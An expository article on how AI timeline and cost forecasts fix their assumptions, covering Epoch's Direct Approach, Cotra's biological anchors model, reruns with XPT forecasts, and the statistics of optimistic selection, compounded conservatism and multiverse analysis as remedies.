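# Standardised assumptions in AI forecasts of compute, cost and capability, and the risk of optimistic selection

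## What an AI forecast assumes and how its assumptions are fixed

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, what they will cost to build and run, or how widely people will use them. Companies, investors and governments act on these estimates. A forecaster has to assume many values that nobody can observe yet, such as the price of a chip or the size of a training run in 2030. A forecast's assumption set is the full list of input values and conditions it depends on.

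Most inputs to an AI forecast have more than one defensible value, so a forecaster can choose the set of defensible assumptions that gives the result the forecaster or sponsor favours, usually sooner, cheaper or more capable AI. This is called optimistic selection. One proposed remedy is the standardised assumption, an input value or condition that a rule fixes for every forecaster in a comparison. Whether this can work depends on which assumptions a forecast contains.

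### One forecast taken apart

In 2023, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI and computing, published a model to estimate when "transformative AI" will arrive, meaning AI that, if widely deployed, would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The model builds on a method called the Direct Approach and bases its estimate on computing power. Its unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer, and a system's training compute is the number of FLOP used to train it.

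For each future year, Epoch multiplies three quantities: spending in dollars on the largest training run (I), the FLOP that a dollar buys (F), and a multiplier for better algorithms (A). If A × I × F exceeds the compute that transformative AI needs (T), Epoch counts transformative AI as achieved. With the 2023 values, $61 million at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar buys about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP before multiplying by A. Several inputs are uncertain, so Epoch draws values for them many times. The share of draws in which A × I × F exceeds T by a given year is the probability that transformative AI is achieved by that year.

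| Input | Unit | What Epoch put in |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | dollars, with growth in % per year | $61 million in 2023, growing 146–246% a year |
| Price of compute | FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2023, rising as chips improve |
| Algorithmic efficiency | factor, or powers of ten, per year | 0.4 powers of ten (about 2.5 times) a year, with a correction |
| Compute needed for the target | FLOP | a wide distribution |
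| Deployment conditions | adoption rates, prices, legal dates | nothing |

Spending cannot grow at such rates forever, so Epoch caps spending on a training run at some share of the world's annual economic output. To price compute, it divides the number of operations a chip performs over its working life by the chip's cost.

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. When it doubles, the developer needs half as many FLOP. Epoch took its rate from computer vision and added a correction in case the systems that matter improve faster or slower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses roughly 3 times a year. Bengio, Clare and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), give 2 to 6 times. These rates differ partly because people choose to measure different things. *A Rosetta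 Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability from the rise in capability at a fixed compute budget. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that there is no single rate, because the answer depends on the baseline: developers working at the largest scale have seen gains in the tens of thousands, and smaller ones far less. If so, using any single efficiency rate in a model is a substantive assumption.

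The compute requirement is the hardest number to defend. Epoch starts from a scaling law, a formula fitted to past models that predicts a model's error from its size N and the amount of training text D: error = E + 306/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28, where E is the error that remains at any scale. A model with a lower error writes text that is harder to tell from a human expert's. Epoch then sets how much text a judge should need to tell the two apart, choosing a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) based on the length of a scientific manuscript. Human judges are slower than an ideal statistical judge, so Epoch adjusts for the difference with a factor whose median is 53. That factor draws on an internal poll, and Epoch describes it as "perhaps the most subjective" of the parameters. Finally, because the method yields something closer to an upper bound than a best guess, Epoch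 shifts the whole distribution towards lower requirements. These steps are defensible, but each involves a judgement that another team could have made differently.

The last row of the table is empty. Deployment conditions are the adoption, regulation, reliability and price that a forecaster assumes when someone puts a capability to use, and Epoch's model has no input for them. Epoch introduces the model as a forecast of when transformative AI "will be deployed", but the calculation stops at the year in which somebody could afford the compute to train it. (The median for that year is 2029 under the current defaults, which Epoch does not offer as its all-things-considered view.)

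### Ability, cost and use

Predicting what an AI system can do is different from predicting what people will do with it, though the two are easily confused. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and the researchers then checked, distinguishes three dates. The first is when a capability exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is when widely used products include it, and the third is when it has measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most valuable work) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to show productivity gains from electricity, though software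 spreads much faster than electric motors did.

A claim about a model's ability is also incomplete without the test conditions. METR, which evaluates AI models, reports a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by the time a skilled human would need. The result can change with the inference budget (the tokens, money or time the system may use on one task) and the harness (the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions).

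Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expects the cost of owning the equivalent of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, to fall from $50,000 in 2023 to $15,000 in 2027. One can accept that forecast and still hold almost any view about what AI systems running on those chips will be able to do. Other forecasters deliberately tie cost and capability together. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, count a capability as achieved only when an AI system has it as cheaply and as reliably as a human. Someone who agrees with them on the facts but counts a single expensive success will date the same capability earlier. Their definition does not require adoption, and they reminded their respondents that regulation, social norms or trouble with integration could delay it.

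### How forecasters fix an input

The simplest way to set an assumption is to extrapolate a trend. Dean takes a historical improvement in chip efficiency of 1.35 times a year and extends it to 2027. A less certain forecaster can give the input a probability distribution, as Epoch does for the largest share of world output that a training run might use (0.0137% to 1.46%, with 80% probability). A forecaster can also set a default value that stays the same unless someone changes it, such as Epoch's price of $5,000 for a top chip.

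A reference case is stricter than a default because every analysis must report results under its prescribed assumptions, whatever else it reports. The nearest thing for AI is probably the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The office encourages departments to use its five scenarios as a "shared baseline" but does not require them to, and the scenarios are mostly narrative.

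Forecasters can avoid deciding which value of an assumption is right by conditioning on a scenario. Karger and colleagues describe slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and ask for forecasts of economic growth under each. The answers are conditional forecasts, meaning that they apply if a scenario holds and don't imply that it will.

Finally, a forecaster can discount plans by a realisation rate, the share of announced projects or requested capacity that gets built or used, as electricity planners in Texas do for data centres. Dean does something close to this with company spending. Microsoft had announced $80 billion for AI in 2025. In the previous year, 55% of its spending had gone to AI servers, and the same share would give $44 billion. Dean expected the share to rise to 70% and arrived at $56 billion. He also raised the shares for Google, Amazon and Meta, and his total for the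 four companies is about 30% higher than the previous year's shares would give. He may well have been right to raise them, but a measured rate no longer constrains a forecaster who can adjust it by judgement.

Some assumptions are in the form of a model's equations, so two teams could agree on every input value and still disagree about them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models what happens to METR's time horizon if compute grows more slowly. In that model, the rate at which algorithms improve depends on how advanced they already are, since ideas may get harder to find, and on the compute that developers spend on experiments, but not on research labour. The stated reasons for leaving out labour are that doing so is plausible and simplifies the mathematics. It also rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up algorithms without extra hardware. In Epoch's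 model, algorithms improve at a rate that does not depend on compute.

### Telling selection from error

In October 2023 Epoch changed its default range for spending growth from 34% to 91% a year to 146% to 246%. The old range came from the trend for the very largest training runs. The new one comes from the trend for all significant runs in its dataset, which Epoch had come to think was a sounder basis. The ranges do not overlap, though either is defensible. Someone who saw only the new range could not tell whether Epoch chose it on better judgement or because it gave a preferred result. Epoch logged the change and gave its reason, which is most of what an outsider can ask for. However, the appendix still lists the old rate, so anyone who rebuilds the model from it will use a different assumption.

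Honest error is a wrong value that could as easily have been wrong in the other direction. Wishful judgement tends to err in one direction, but the forecaster believes the number. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns in large construction projects, calls this self-deception in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) and contrasts it with strategic misrepresentation, where promoters bias a forecast on purpose. Optimistic selection can be deliberate or only half-conscious. It differs from the others because a reviewer who checks the inputs one at a time will find nothing false.

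Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) that a long run of errors can reveal intent. People learn from experience, so if cost estimates stay too low decade after decade, honest optimism is an unlikely explanation. However, a funder who always picks the projects with the lowest estimates will see overruns on average even if every estimator was honest. The argument also applies poorly to AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecast of AGI's arrival has yet resolved, so forecasters have had little to learn from.

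A survey average can also lean optimistic without anyone choosing an assumption. People who expect great things of AI are probably more likely to become AI researchers, and so to be included in surveys of researchers. Sarma and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of expert surveys. A rule about input values would not correct this bias, because it comes from who the forecasters are.

### Whom a result favours

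What counts as optimistic depends on who is using the forecast. A company raising money benefits from forecasts of high capability and low cost. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent, and that the firms investing the most often make the most aggressive claims about timelines.

The same company may instead want low measured capability when it argues that a model is safe to release, and testing with a small inference budget or a bare harness is one way to get it. The incentive is clear in theory, but direct evidence that developers act on it is limited. Sarma and colleagues report that laboratories may be reluctant to share figures on how far AI automates their own research, partly because they worry about regulators and their reputation. Such reluctance does not show that laboratories choose test conditions to score low.

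Whether an assumption is "conservative" depends on the decision the forecast is for, so an instruction to "be conservative" is incomplete unless it names that decision. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the growth rates of hardware, investment and algorithmic efficiency into a single rate for "effective compute", and describes its figure of about 10 times a year as a conservative estimate, meaning on the slow side. A slow estimate is cautious for an investor, but for an inspector looking for secret training runs, the cautious assumption is fast progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that better hardware and algorithms let a developer reach a given capability with less equipment, so inspectors have to watch more of the world's compute.

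### Common values, free choice or scenarios

Some argue for common assumptions because they make forecasts comparable. If two forecasts use the same inputs, any remaining difference must come from the models, and sponsors have fewer chances to hide a preference in the assumptions. The Government Office for Science similarly hopes its shared baseline will make planning more consistent across departments.

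The main objection is shared error, where a mistake in a common assumption affects every forecast that uses it and so does not average out. Suppose a rule had required forecasts to assume that time horizons double every seven months, the rate cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Government Office for Science, drawing on METR, puts the horizon for software tasks at about 4 minutes in March 2024 and 12 hours in February 2026, at around 50% success. Doubling every seven months would have raised it to only about 40 minutes over that period. Comparing two endpoints is a crude test, but every forecast using that rule would have been far too low, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that they were right.

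Others would let forecasters choose their inputs but require them to publish a sensitivity analysis, which reruns the forecast with changed inputs to see how far the result moves. Sarma and colleagues want this for the influential compute-based models, along with adversarial checks by independent bodies, and they value structured disagreement above consensus. This approach preserves competing assumptions, but it leaves the headline figure to the forecaster and tests only the inputs the forecaster thought to vary. It can easily miss an assumption built into an equation, such as the omission of research labour described above.

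A third camp would replace the central forecast with a set of scenarios. CFG (2025), a European think tank, offers five futures for advanced AI, from a plateau to rapid takeoff. The Government Office for Science assigns no likelihoods to its own five scenarios, arguing that more data or calculation cannot resolve uncertainty this deep. Researchers can still share assumptions without predicting an outcome. Climate researchers, for example, have a shared set of storylines about how society might develop, the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, and the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) stresses that such scenarios are not predictive.

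Using scenarios still involves choices. The first version of the British set started from 32 combinations of five uncertainties, each with two extremes. Tests for coherence cut these to 13, and experts voted for the final five. Readers who get no likelihoods can also plan for whichever future suits them, and an engineer sizing a power line eventually needs a number. Karger and colleagues try to combine scenarios with likelihoods by asking each respondent for a forecast within every scenario and, separately, for the probability of each scenario. A critic can then accept one and dispute the other.

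## The arithmetic of choosing favourable assumptions

When a forecaster sees several results before choosing which one to publish, the choice adds a bias even if every input is defensible. Under simple assumptions, one can calculate the size of that bias.

### The lowest of ten estimates

Suppose an analyst estimates the cost of a training run under ten defensible assumption sets. Cost estimates tend to miss by ratios rather than by fixed sums, so logarithms make the calculation easier. Write C for the true cost and Cᵢ for estimate number i. Then

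ln Cᵢ = ln C + σZᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm, Zᵢ is the error of estimate i counted in standard deviations, and σ (sigma) is the size of one standard deviation, the usual measure of scatter. Let σ equal ln 2. An estimate that is one standard deviation too low is then half the true cost, and one that is one standard deviation too high is double. Assume also that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on zero, and that they are independent, meaning that one error carries no information about another. About two-thirds of the estimates will lie between half and twice the true cost, and each is as likely to be too high as too low.

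Now suppose the sponsor publishes the lowest of the ten estimates. It exceeds the true cost only if all ten do, which has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. More generally, if F(z) is the probability that a single error is below z, the lowest of n errors is below z with probability 1 − [1 − F(z)]ⁿ, because it is above z only when all n errors are. For ten normal errors, the mean of this distribution is −1.54, so the published figure is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low. One standard deviation is a factor of two, so the figure understates the cost by a factor of about 2^1.54, or 2.9. A run that really costs $290 million would typically appear in the forecast at $100 million.

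Choosing the lower of two estimates produces a bias of 0.56 standard deviations, a factor of about 1.5. Choosing the lowest of three gives 0.85, or a factor of 1.8. The bias then grows slowly, reaching about 2.04, or a factor of 4.1, with thirty estimates. The same figures apply, with the sign reversed, to someone who reports the highest of several results, such as a developer who submits many versions of a model to a public leaderboard and keeps the best score.

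An analyst who reruns a model until the output looks reasonable is also choosing among results, and probably couldn't say afterwards how many results there were.

### The optimizer's curse

Choosing favourable assumptions creates a bias similar to one known in decision analysis. Suppose someone estimates the value of several alternatives, such as investment projects, and picks the one with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) prove that the chosen alternative should be expected to fall short of its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

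*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) proves in two steps that the average disappointment from choosing the alternative with the highest estimate can't be negative. V is an estimated value and μ (mu) a true value. A star marks the alternative with the highest estimate, and b marks the one that is truly best. The disappointment is V\* − μ\*. No alternative is truly better than b, so μ\* can't exceed μ_b, and V\* − μ\* is at least V\* − μ_b. No estimate is higher than V\*, so V\* − μ_b is at least V_b − μ_b, which is the error of one particular estimate and averages zero.

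The proof does not require the errors to be normally distributed or independent, but those assumptions substantially affect the size of the bias. If the ten errors are spread evenly over a range instead of following a bell curve, the bias is 1.42 standard deviations. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has one long tail, the bias is 1.93 standard deviations when the tail points in the favourable direction and 0.90 when it points the other way.

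The expected disappointment also depends on how much the true values differ. Investment projects usually differ in what they are worth, whereas ten forecasts of one training run all estimate the same number. Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as, in a sense, the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell the alternatives apart. With three alternatives, separating the true values by one standard deviation lowers the expected disappointment from 0.85 to 0.54. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a mistake in the simulation, which a consultant, Tim Nieman, found. Smith and Winkler (2007) published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. These show that the bias shrinks much more slowly than first reported as the true values move apart.

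Their remedy is Bayesian. The analyst starts from a prior, the distribution of values they thought plausible before seeing the estimates, and moves each estimate towards it by an amount that depends on how noisy the estimate is. Choosing among the adjusted values no longer produces disappointment on average. Ben-Haim asks where the analyst would get these probability distributions, a fair question for AI forecasts. When all the estimates concern the same quantity, the correct adjustment also depends on every estimate, or at least on how many there were and how widely they scattered, and someone reading a single published forecast usually knows neither.

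### Favourable inputs multiplied together

A forecaster can get a similar result without comparing finished forecasts, by choosing a slightly favourable value for each input. Many AI forecasts, including Epoch's, multiply their inputs together, so these small biases multiply too.

Suppose a forecast is the product of five independent inputs, the logarithm of each input is normally distributed with the same standard deviation, s, and the forecaster sets each input at its 75th percentile, the value it has a one-in-four chance of exceeding. Each logarithm is then 0.674s above its median. Multiplying the inputs adds their logarithms, so the logarithm of the product is 5 × 0.674s = 3.37s above its median. Its standard deviation is only √5 × s, or 2.24s, because independent highs and lows partly cancel. The forecast is therefore about 1.51 standard deviations above the median, near the 93rd percentile.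 With ten inputs, it would be near the 98th.

If a forecast multiplies five inputs, each with a standard deviation of a factor of two, choosing favourable values that each seem believable on their own can make the product about ten times its median.

Risk assessors have studied the same problem with cautious assumptions instead of optimistic ones. *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* (Bogen, 1994) shows that when an assessor sets several independent inputs at a given upper percentile, their product lies at a higher percentile, and the gap may be substantial. *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Cullen, 1994) examines the same gap. Researchers were then turning to Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws inputs at random and which Epoch also uses. Simulation removes the compounding only if the input distributions are unbiased, because a forecaster can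 bias a distribution as easily as a single number.

The 93rd percentile figure assumes that the inputs are independent and equally uncertain. If every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the same five choices put the product near the 81st percentile, and if the inputs are perfectly correlated, it stays at the 75th. It also stays close to the 75th if one input is far more uncertain than the rest. A forecaster who wants the 75th percentile of the product of five independent, equally uncertain inputs should set each input at about the 62nd.

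### What fixing some of the inputs achieves

Suppose a rule fixes half of the inputs, all equally uncertain, and leaves the rest free. If a forecaster still picks the best of ten complete forecasts, the selection bias shrinks by only about 29%. The bias is 1.54 times the standard deviation of the forecasts. Fixing half of the inputs halves the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the standard deviation falls to 1/√2, or 71%, of its original value. The bias therefore falls from 1.54 to 1.09 times the original standard deviation.

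Fixing inputs that account for a share f of the variance leaves a fraction √(1 − f) of the bias, so halving the bias requires fixing inputs that account for three-quarters of the variance. When inputs contribute unequally, which ones are fixed matters far more than how many. Fixing a single input that accounts for 80% of the variance removes 55% of the bias. This is a problem for AI forecasts because the compute requirement is far more uncertain than a chip price and harder to standardise.

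The forecaster can also respond to the rule by trying more combinations of the inputs that remain free. In the example, trying a little over forty assumption sets instead of ten would restore all of the original bias. A forecaster with a spreadsheet can do this in an afternoon, so the extra work is much less of a deterrent than it would be if each set required a new study by consultants.

Rules work better against a forecaster who skews each input separately. The shifts then add up on the log scale, so fixing half of the inputs at fair values removes half of the total shift. To restore the full shift, the forecaster would have to move each free input from the 75th percentile to about the 91st, which a reviewer is much more likely to notice.

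### When the common value is wrong

All this assumes that the rule prescribes good values. If it doesn't, the forecasts made under it have a shared error. Write the error of forecast i as

c + eᵢ

where c is the shared error, which comes from the common assumptions, and eᵢ is the individual error, which comes from everything else. Let τ² (tau squared) be the variance of c and v the variance of each eᵢ, and assume that the shared and individual errors are all independent of one another. Averaging n forecasts cancels much of the individual error but leaves c untouched, so the variance of the average is

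τ² + v/n

If τ² and v are both 1, the average of ten forecasts has a variance of 1.1, and the average of a hundred has a variance of 1.01. The disagreement among forecasters reflects only v, because they all share the error c. Someone who used that disagreement to judge the average of ten would expect a typical error of about 0.32 standard deviations, when it is actually 1.05. An over-optimistic growth assumption in a public budget likewise introduces a shared error into every estimate that relies on it.

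In the example of the ten cost estimates, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) can be used to work out how wrong a common value can be before free choice is better. With errors measured in standard deviations, the average squared error for the lowest of ten is the square of its bias plus its variance. That is 1.54² + 0.34 = 2.71, and its square root is 1.65. A rule that fixes the whole estimate at one value is therefore more accurate than the sponsor's free choice as long as that value is less than about 1.65 standard deviations from the truth. In money, the official cost could be three times too high or three times too low and still be more accurate.

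This is a strong case for rules if the alternative is a sponsor who always picks the lowest figure. However, an honest forecaster who picks one of the ten without looking at the results has a root-mean-square error of only 1, and the average of all ten, taken on the log scale, has an error of 0.32. The official value would have to be much more accurate to improve on either.

### A reader who expects selection

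A reader who knows that the published figure is the lowest of ten estimates can correct for the selection by adding back the expected 1.54 standard deviations. The corrected figure has a scatter of 0.59 standard deviations, compared with 1 for a single estimate picked at random. So the selected figure is more informative than a random one to a reader who knows exactly how the sponsor chose it.

*Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a decision maker who sees one random draw with one who sees the highest of k draws and knows it is the highest. With normally distributed errors, the second always does better, and the advantage grows with k. With exponentially distributed errors, the second does worse, because the long upper tail spreads out the extreme values. Selection makes no difference when the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like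 curve. The highest draw is more informative than a random one if the errors have a thinner upper tail than the Gumbel, and less informative if they have a thicker one.

How much the lowest draw varies depends on the lower tail of the distribution. An exponential distribution has a sharp floor, and the lowest of ten draws from it has a tenth of the scatter of a single draw. Di Tillio and colleagues also show that selecting the highest and selecting the lowest can't both be harmful. If someone draws twice and tosses a coin to decide whether to show the higher or the lower result, a viewer who doesn't know how the coin landed is in effect seeing one random draw. Telling the viewer whether it is the higher or the lower result can only help.

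Some examiners use selection deliberately. Candidates for French teaching posts draw two subjects at random and choose the one they prefer. An examiner who takes this choice into account may learn more than if the subject had been assigned at random.

The following table gives root-mean-square errors for the ten cost estimates, in standard deviations of a single estimate. The last column is for the case where half of the variance comes from an error that all the estimates share, so it also applies to ten forecasts made under a rule that fixes half of the inputs at values no better than the forecasters would have chosen.

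| What the reader uses | Independent errors | Half of the variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of ten, at face value | 1.65 | 1.36 |
| One estimate picked without regard to its result | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Lowest of ten, corrected for selection | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| Average of all ten | 0.32 | 0.74 |

The rule helps a reader who takes a selected forecast at face value (top row), but it more than doubles the error for someone who could have seen all ten forecasts (bottom row). Whether to impose common values therefore depends partly on how much selection there is and partly on whether a rule-maker can find better values than the forecasters would.

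I would be wary of relying on the suspicious reader, though, because the correction requires knowing how many alternatives the forecaster tried. A reader who corrects for ten alternatives when an honest forecaster made only one estimate ends up with an error of 1.84, which is larger than the error of a credulous reader facing a selected figure. In the model of Di Tillio and colleagues, a reader who can't observe the number tried can still work it out from the sponsor's costs and incentives. Readers of AI forecasts rarely know enough about the forecaster's costs or incentives to do that.

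### Publishing every defensible result

The bottom row of the table suggests another remedy, to publish all ten results. Empirical researchers have developed this approach furthest, because they face much the same problem when they prepare data. Short et al. (2026) observe in *Multicurious*, a guide to the method, that researchers' choices are often defensible but rarely have strong theory behind them.

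Steegen et al. (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, reanalysed two studies of whether fertility affects women's religious and political attitudes differently depending on whether they are in a relationship. The original researchers had found such an effect on religiosity in the first study, which had 275 participants. Turning the questionnaires into a data set involved five choices, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile, and for several of these the same research group had used other options in other papers. Steegen et al. built a data set for every consistent combination of options, 120 in all, and repeated the test on each. Only 7 gave a statistically significant result, compared with 88 of 210 in the second study.

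Steegen et al. call this a multiverse analysis. It can show both that a result is fragile and why. In the second study, much of the variation came from one ambiguous answer, "dating or involved with only one partner", which could mean either single or committed. A clearer question would have cut the first study's 120 data sets to 40. A forecaster could use the method to find out which input is most worth measuring better.

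Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, propose a similar method in three steps. Researchers list all the reasonable, non-redundant ways to run the analysis, plot the results in order of size with the choices behind each, and test whether the whole set differs from what chance would produce. Their main example is a study claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Critics had published four letters, each presenting the analysis its writers preferred. Simonsohn and colleagues found 1,728 reasonable analyses, with estimates ranging from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were in the direction the study claimed, but only 37 were statistically significant. Twenty analyses showed the opposite effect, so somebody who wanted that result could have chosen one of them.

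The third step was to shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which destroys any real link between name and deaths, and rerun all 1,728 analyses many times to see what chance alone produces. AI forecasts have no equivalent of the names to shuffle, so only the first two steps apply to them. Those steps take little computation, since a model with five disputed inputs and three defensible values for each needs 243 runs.

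The limits of preregistration give the clearest argument for publishing the full set of results rather than fixing one value. Researchers who preregister commit to an analysis before they see the data. A standardised assumption is a similar commitment made by somebody else, and it stops the forecaster from choosing a value after seeing the result. But Simonsohn and colleagues point out that if two valid analyses lead to different conclusions, committing to one in advance means committing blindly to its conclusion. Steegen et al. also object that the choice is still arbitrary and that nobody can see how much depends on it. With the full set of results, a reader who disputes an assumption can look up the forecast under the alternative. Readers can also see the error that a fixed value would introduce into every forecast that used it, at least for those inputs that the forecaster varied.

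Publishing everything also has weaknesses. The results usually come from the same data or equations, so their errors are far from independent, and averaging them helps much less than the 0.32 figure implies. The share of runs that reach some milestone by 2030 is also not the probability that it will happen, since a forecaster can raise that share just by adding more variants of a fast assumption. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses*, a 2025 tutorial, warns that researchers can still selectively add or omit alternatives, and proposes asking a wider group of people to supply them. This seems to me the right idea because it takes the choice away from the sponsor, although a group of people who all expect fast progress would not be much of a check.

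Di Tillio and colleagues show that a sponsor who may disclose as many results as they like can end up disclosing all of them, because readers take any omission as bad news. But if results take a lot of effort to read and little to produce, readers can do better by agreeing to look at only one and allowing for how it was selected. This assumes that readers understand the sponsor's position very well, and accuracy improves slowly as the sponsor searches through more results. With normally distributed errors, the corrected best of a hundred estimates still has an error of 0.43, against 0.10 for the average of all hundred. Still, few people will study 243 forecasts, so whoever writes the summary has to choose a headline figure. A reference case can at least settle that choice in advance, while the other 242 results stay available to anyone who doubts it.

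## What happens when AI timeline models are rerun with other inputs

AI forecasters rarely publish every defensible result, but several have made their timeline models public, and other people have rerun those models with the same equations but some different inputs. If the forecast date moves by decades, the original date depended heavily on the inputs that changed.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra published her "biological anchors" model in 2020 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She wanted to know when somebody could afford enough compute to train transformative AI. She started with the compute that training would take using the methods of 2020. Nobody knew that figure, so she took six reference points from biology, including estimates of the brain's computing capacity, and combined them into a wide probability distribution. The rest of the model is two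 short calculations for each future year:

affordable compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar

required compute = requirement with 2020 methods ÷ improvement in algorithms since 2020

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution in which the required compute is affordable in that year. Cotra's best guesses gave about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. Her own median for transformative AI was 2050, and in 2022 she brought it forward to 2040.

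Also in 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Over several months, 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) and 89 experts made predictions about catastrophic risks. Some of the questions resembled Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post written with the institute.

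| Input | Cotra | XPT superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

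With the superforecasters' inputs, the probability by 2050 fell from 46% to about 20%, with an overall median of around 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave a median of about 2065, and their most conservative inputs gave one after 2100.

Multiplying the starting values for spending and FLOP per dollar gives 3.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP for Cotra and about 2.5 × 10²⁵ for the superforecasters, roughly 155 times less, though the superforecasters' figures are for a year earlier. The growth rates then widen the gap. At a constant rate, spending that doubles every 2.5 years grows 64-fold in fifteen years, while spending that doubles every 8.4 years grows less than fourfold. Hadshar found that spending growth was the largest single cause of the later date, and that spending growth and the falling price of compute together accounted for most of the difference.

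Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the tournament's questions. One question was about the retail price of a chip, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts large companies get, which she estimated at a factor of two to three. The algorithms question was about image recognition, where progress is probably easier than on anything as broad as transformative AI. These differences likely explain much of why the superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithms and more pessimistic about the other inputs.

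The tournament had no question about the compute requirement, so Hadshar kept Cotra's distribution, even though the requirement is one of the most uncertain inputs and the model is very sensitive to it. If the requirement is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are consistent with transformative AI arriving very soon.

The superforecasters wouldn't have accepted the new date either. Cotra's model with their inputs gives about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but their median answer in a survey at the end of the tournament was 3.75%. The survey defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, whereas the model only estimates whether somebody can afford the compute. Most of the disagreement between Cotra and the superforecasters must therefore come from something other than the inputs Hadshar changed. The superforecasters may have expected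 a higher compute requirement, or doubted that affordable compute leads to explosive growth.

### The Direct Approach with XPT inputs

Epoch's 2023 Direct Approach also compares how much compute is affordable with how much is required, but it estimates the requirement from scaling laws instead of biology. Hadshar reran this model too, using the tournament's forecasts for current spending, growth in spending and the rate of algorithmic progress, and left the other inputs at Epoch's defaults.

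| Inputs | Median year | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's 2023 defaults | 2036 | 70% | 76% | 80% |
| XPT experts | 2052 | 49% | 65% | 74% |
| XPT superforecasters | 2065 | 38% | 53% | 66% |

The superforecasters' inputs move the median by 29 years but lower the cumulative probability at 2100 by only 14 percentage points. With Epoch's defaults, the probability reaches 70% by 2050 and gains only ten more points by 2100. Comparing only the medians makes the two forecasts look further apart than they are over the whole century.

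Spending growth again had the largest effect, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch's range for spending growth at the time was 34% to 91% a year. Over ten years, that raises the cost of the largest training run from $60 million to between about $1.1 billion and $40 billion. The superforecasters' range was 6.4% to 11%, which raises their starting figure of $35 million to no more than $100 million. Some of the tournament's teams argued that training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years, that text data would run short, and that companies would cut back as funding became more expensive. Those who expected more spending pointed to competition between rich companies and between the United States and China. The low forecasts proved wrong, since by 2023 at least one training run had already cost more than the superforecasters expected for 2024.

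Whether an input counts as optimistic depends on the model it goes into. The superforecasters' median forecast was that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every 1.6 years, a reduction of about 0.19 powers of ten a year. That is faster than Cotra's rate, which works out at 0.09 to 0.15, but slower than the bottom of Epoch's range, 0.21. The same tournament forecast therefore moved Cotra's date earlier and Epoch's later.

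These results are hard to check exactly. The model draws values at random, so Hadshar averaged five runs for each set of inputs. Three of about fifty runs gave a result later than 2100, many decades from the others, and the team excluded them as probable glitches after consulting Epoch. Hadshar also gives two different ranges for Epoch's default rate of algorithmic progress, 0.21 to 0.65 powers of ten a year in some tables and 0.35 to 0.75 in another.

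The default result has also changed. Hadshar's median of 2036 predates Epoch's decision in October 2023 to assume much faster growth in spending, and the current defaults give 2029. *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the model by Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, gives a default median of 2033. "Epoch's median" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified.

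Convergence Analysis also varied two inputs that the tournament did not cover: the amount of text a judge should need to identify an AI system, and the factor that adjusts for slow human judges. For example, if an ideal judge could identify a chess program after 25 moves and the factor is 10, a human needs 250 moves. Doubling the factor has the same effect as halving the amount of text required. Both make the test easier for the AI system and bring the date forward. Convergence Analysis found the forecast fairly sensitive to both inputs. However, Epoch's interactive tool stalls when a user enters values too far from the original range, which limits the alternatives an outsider can try.

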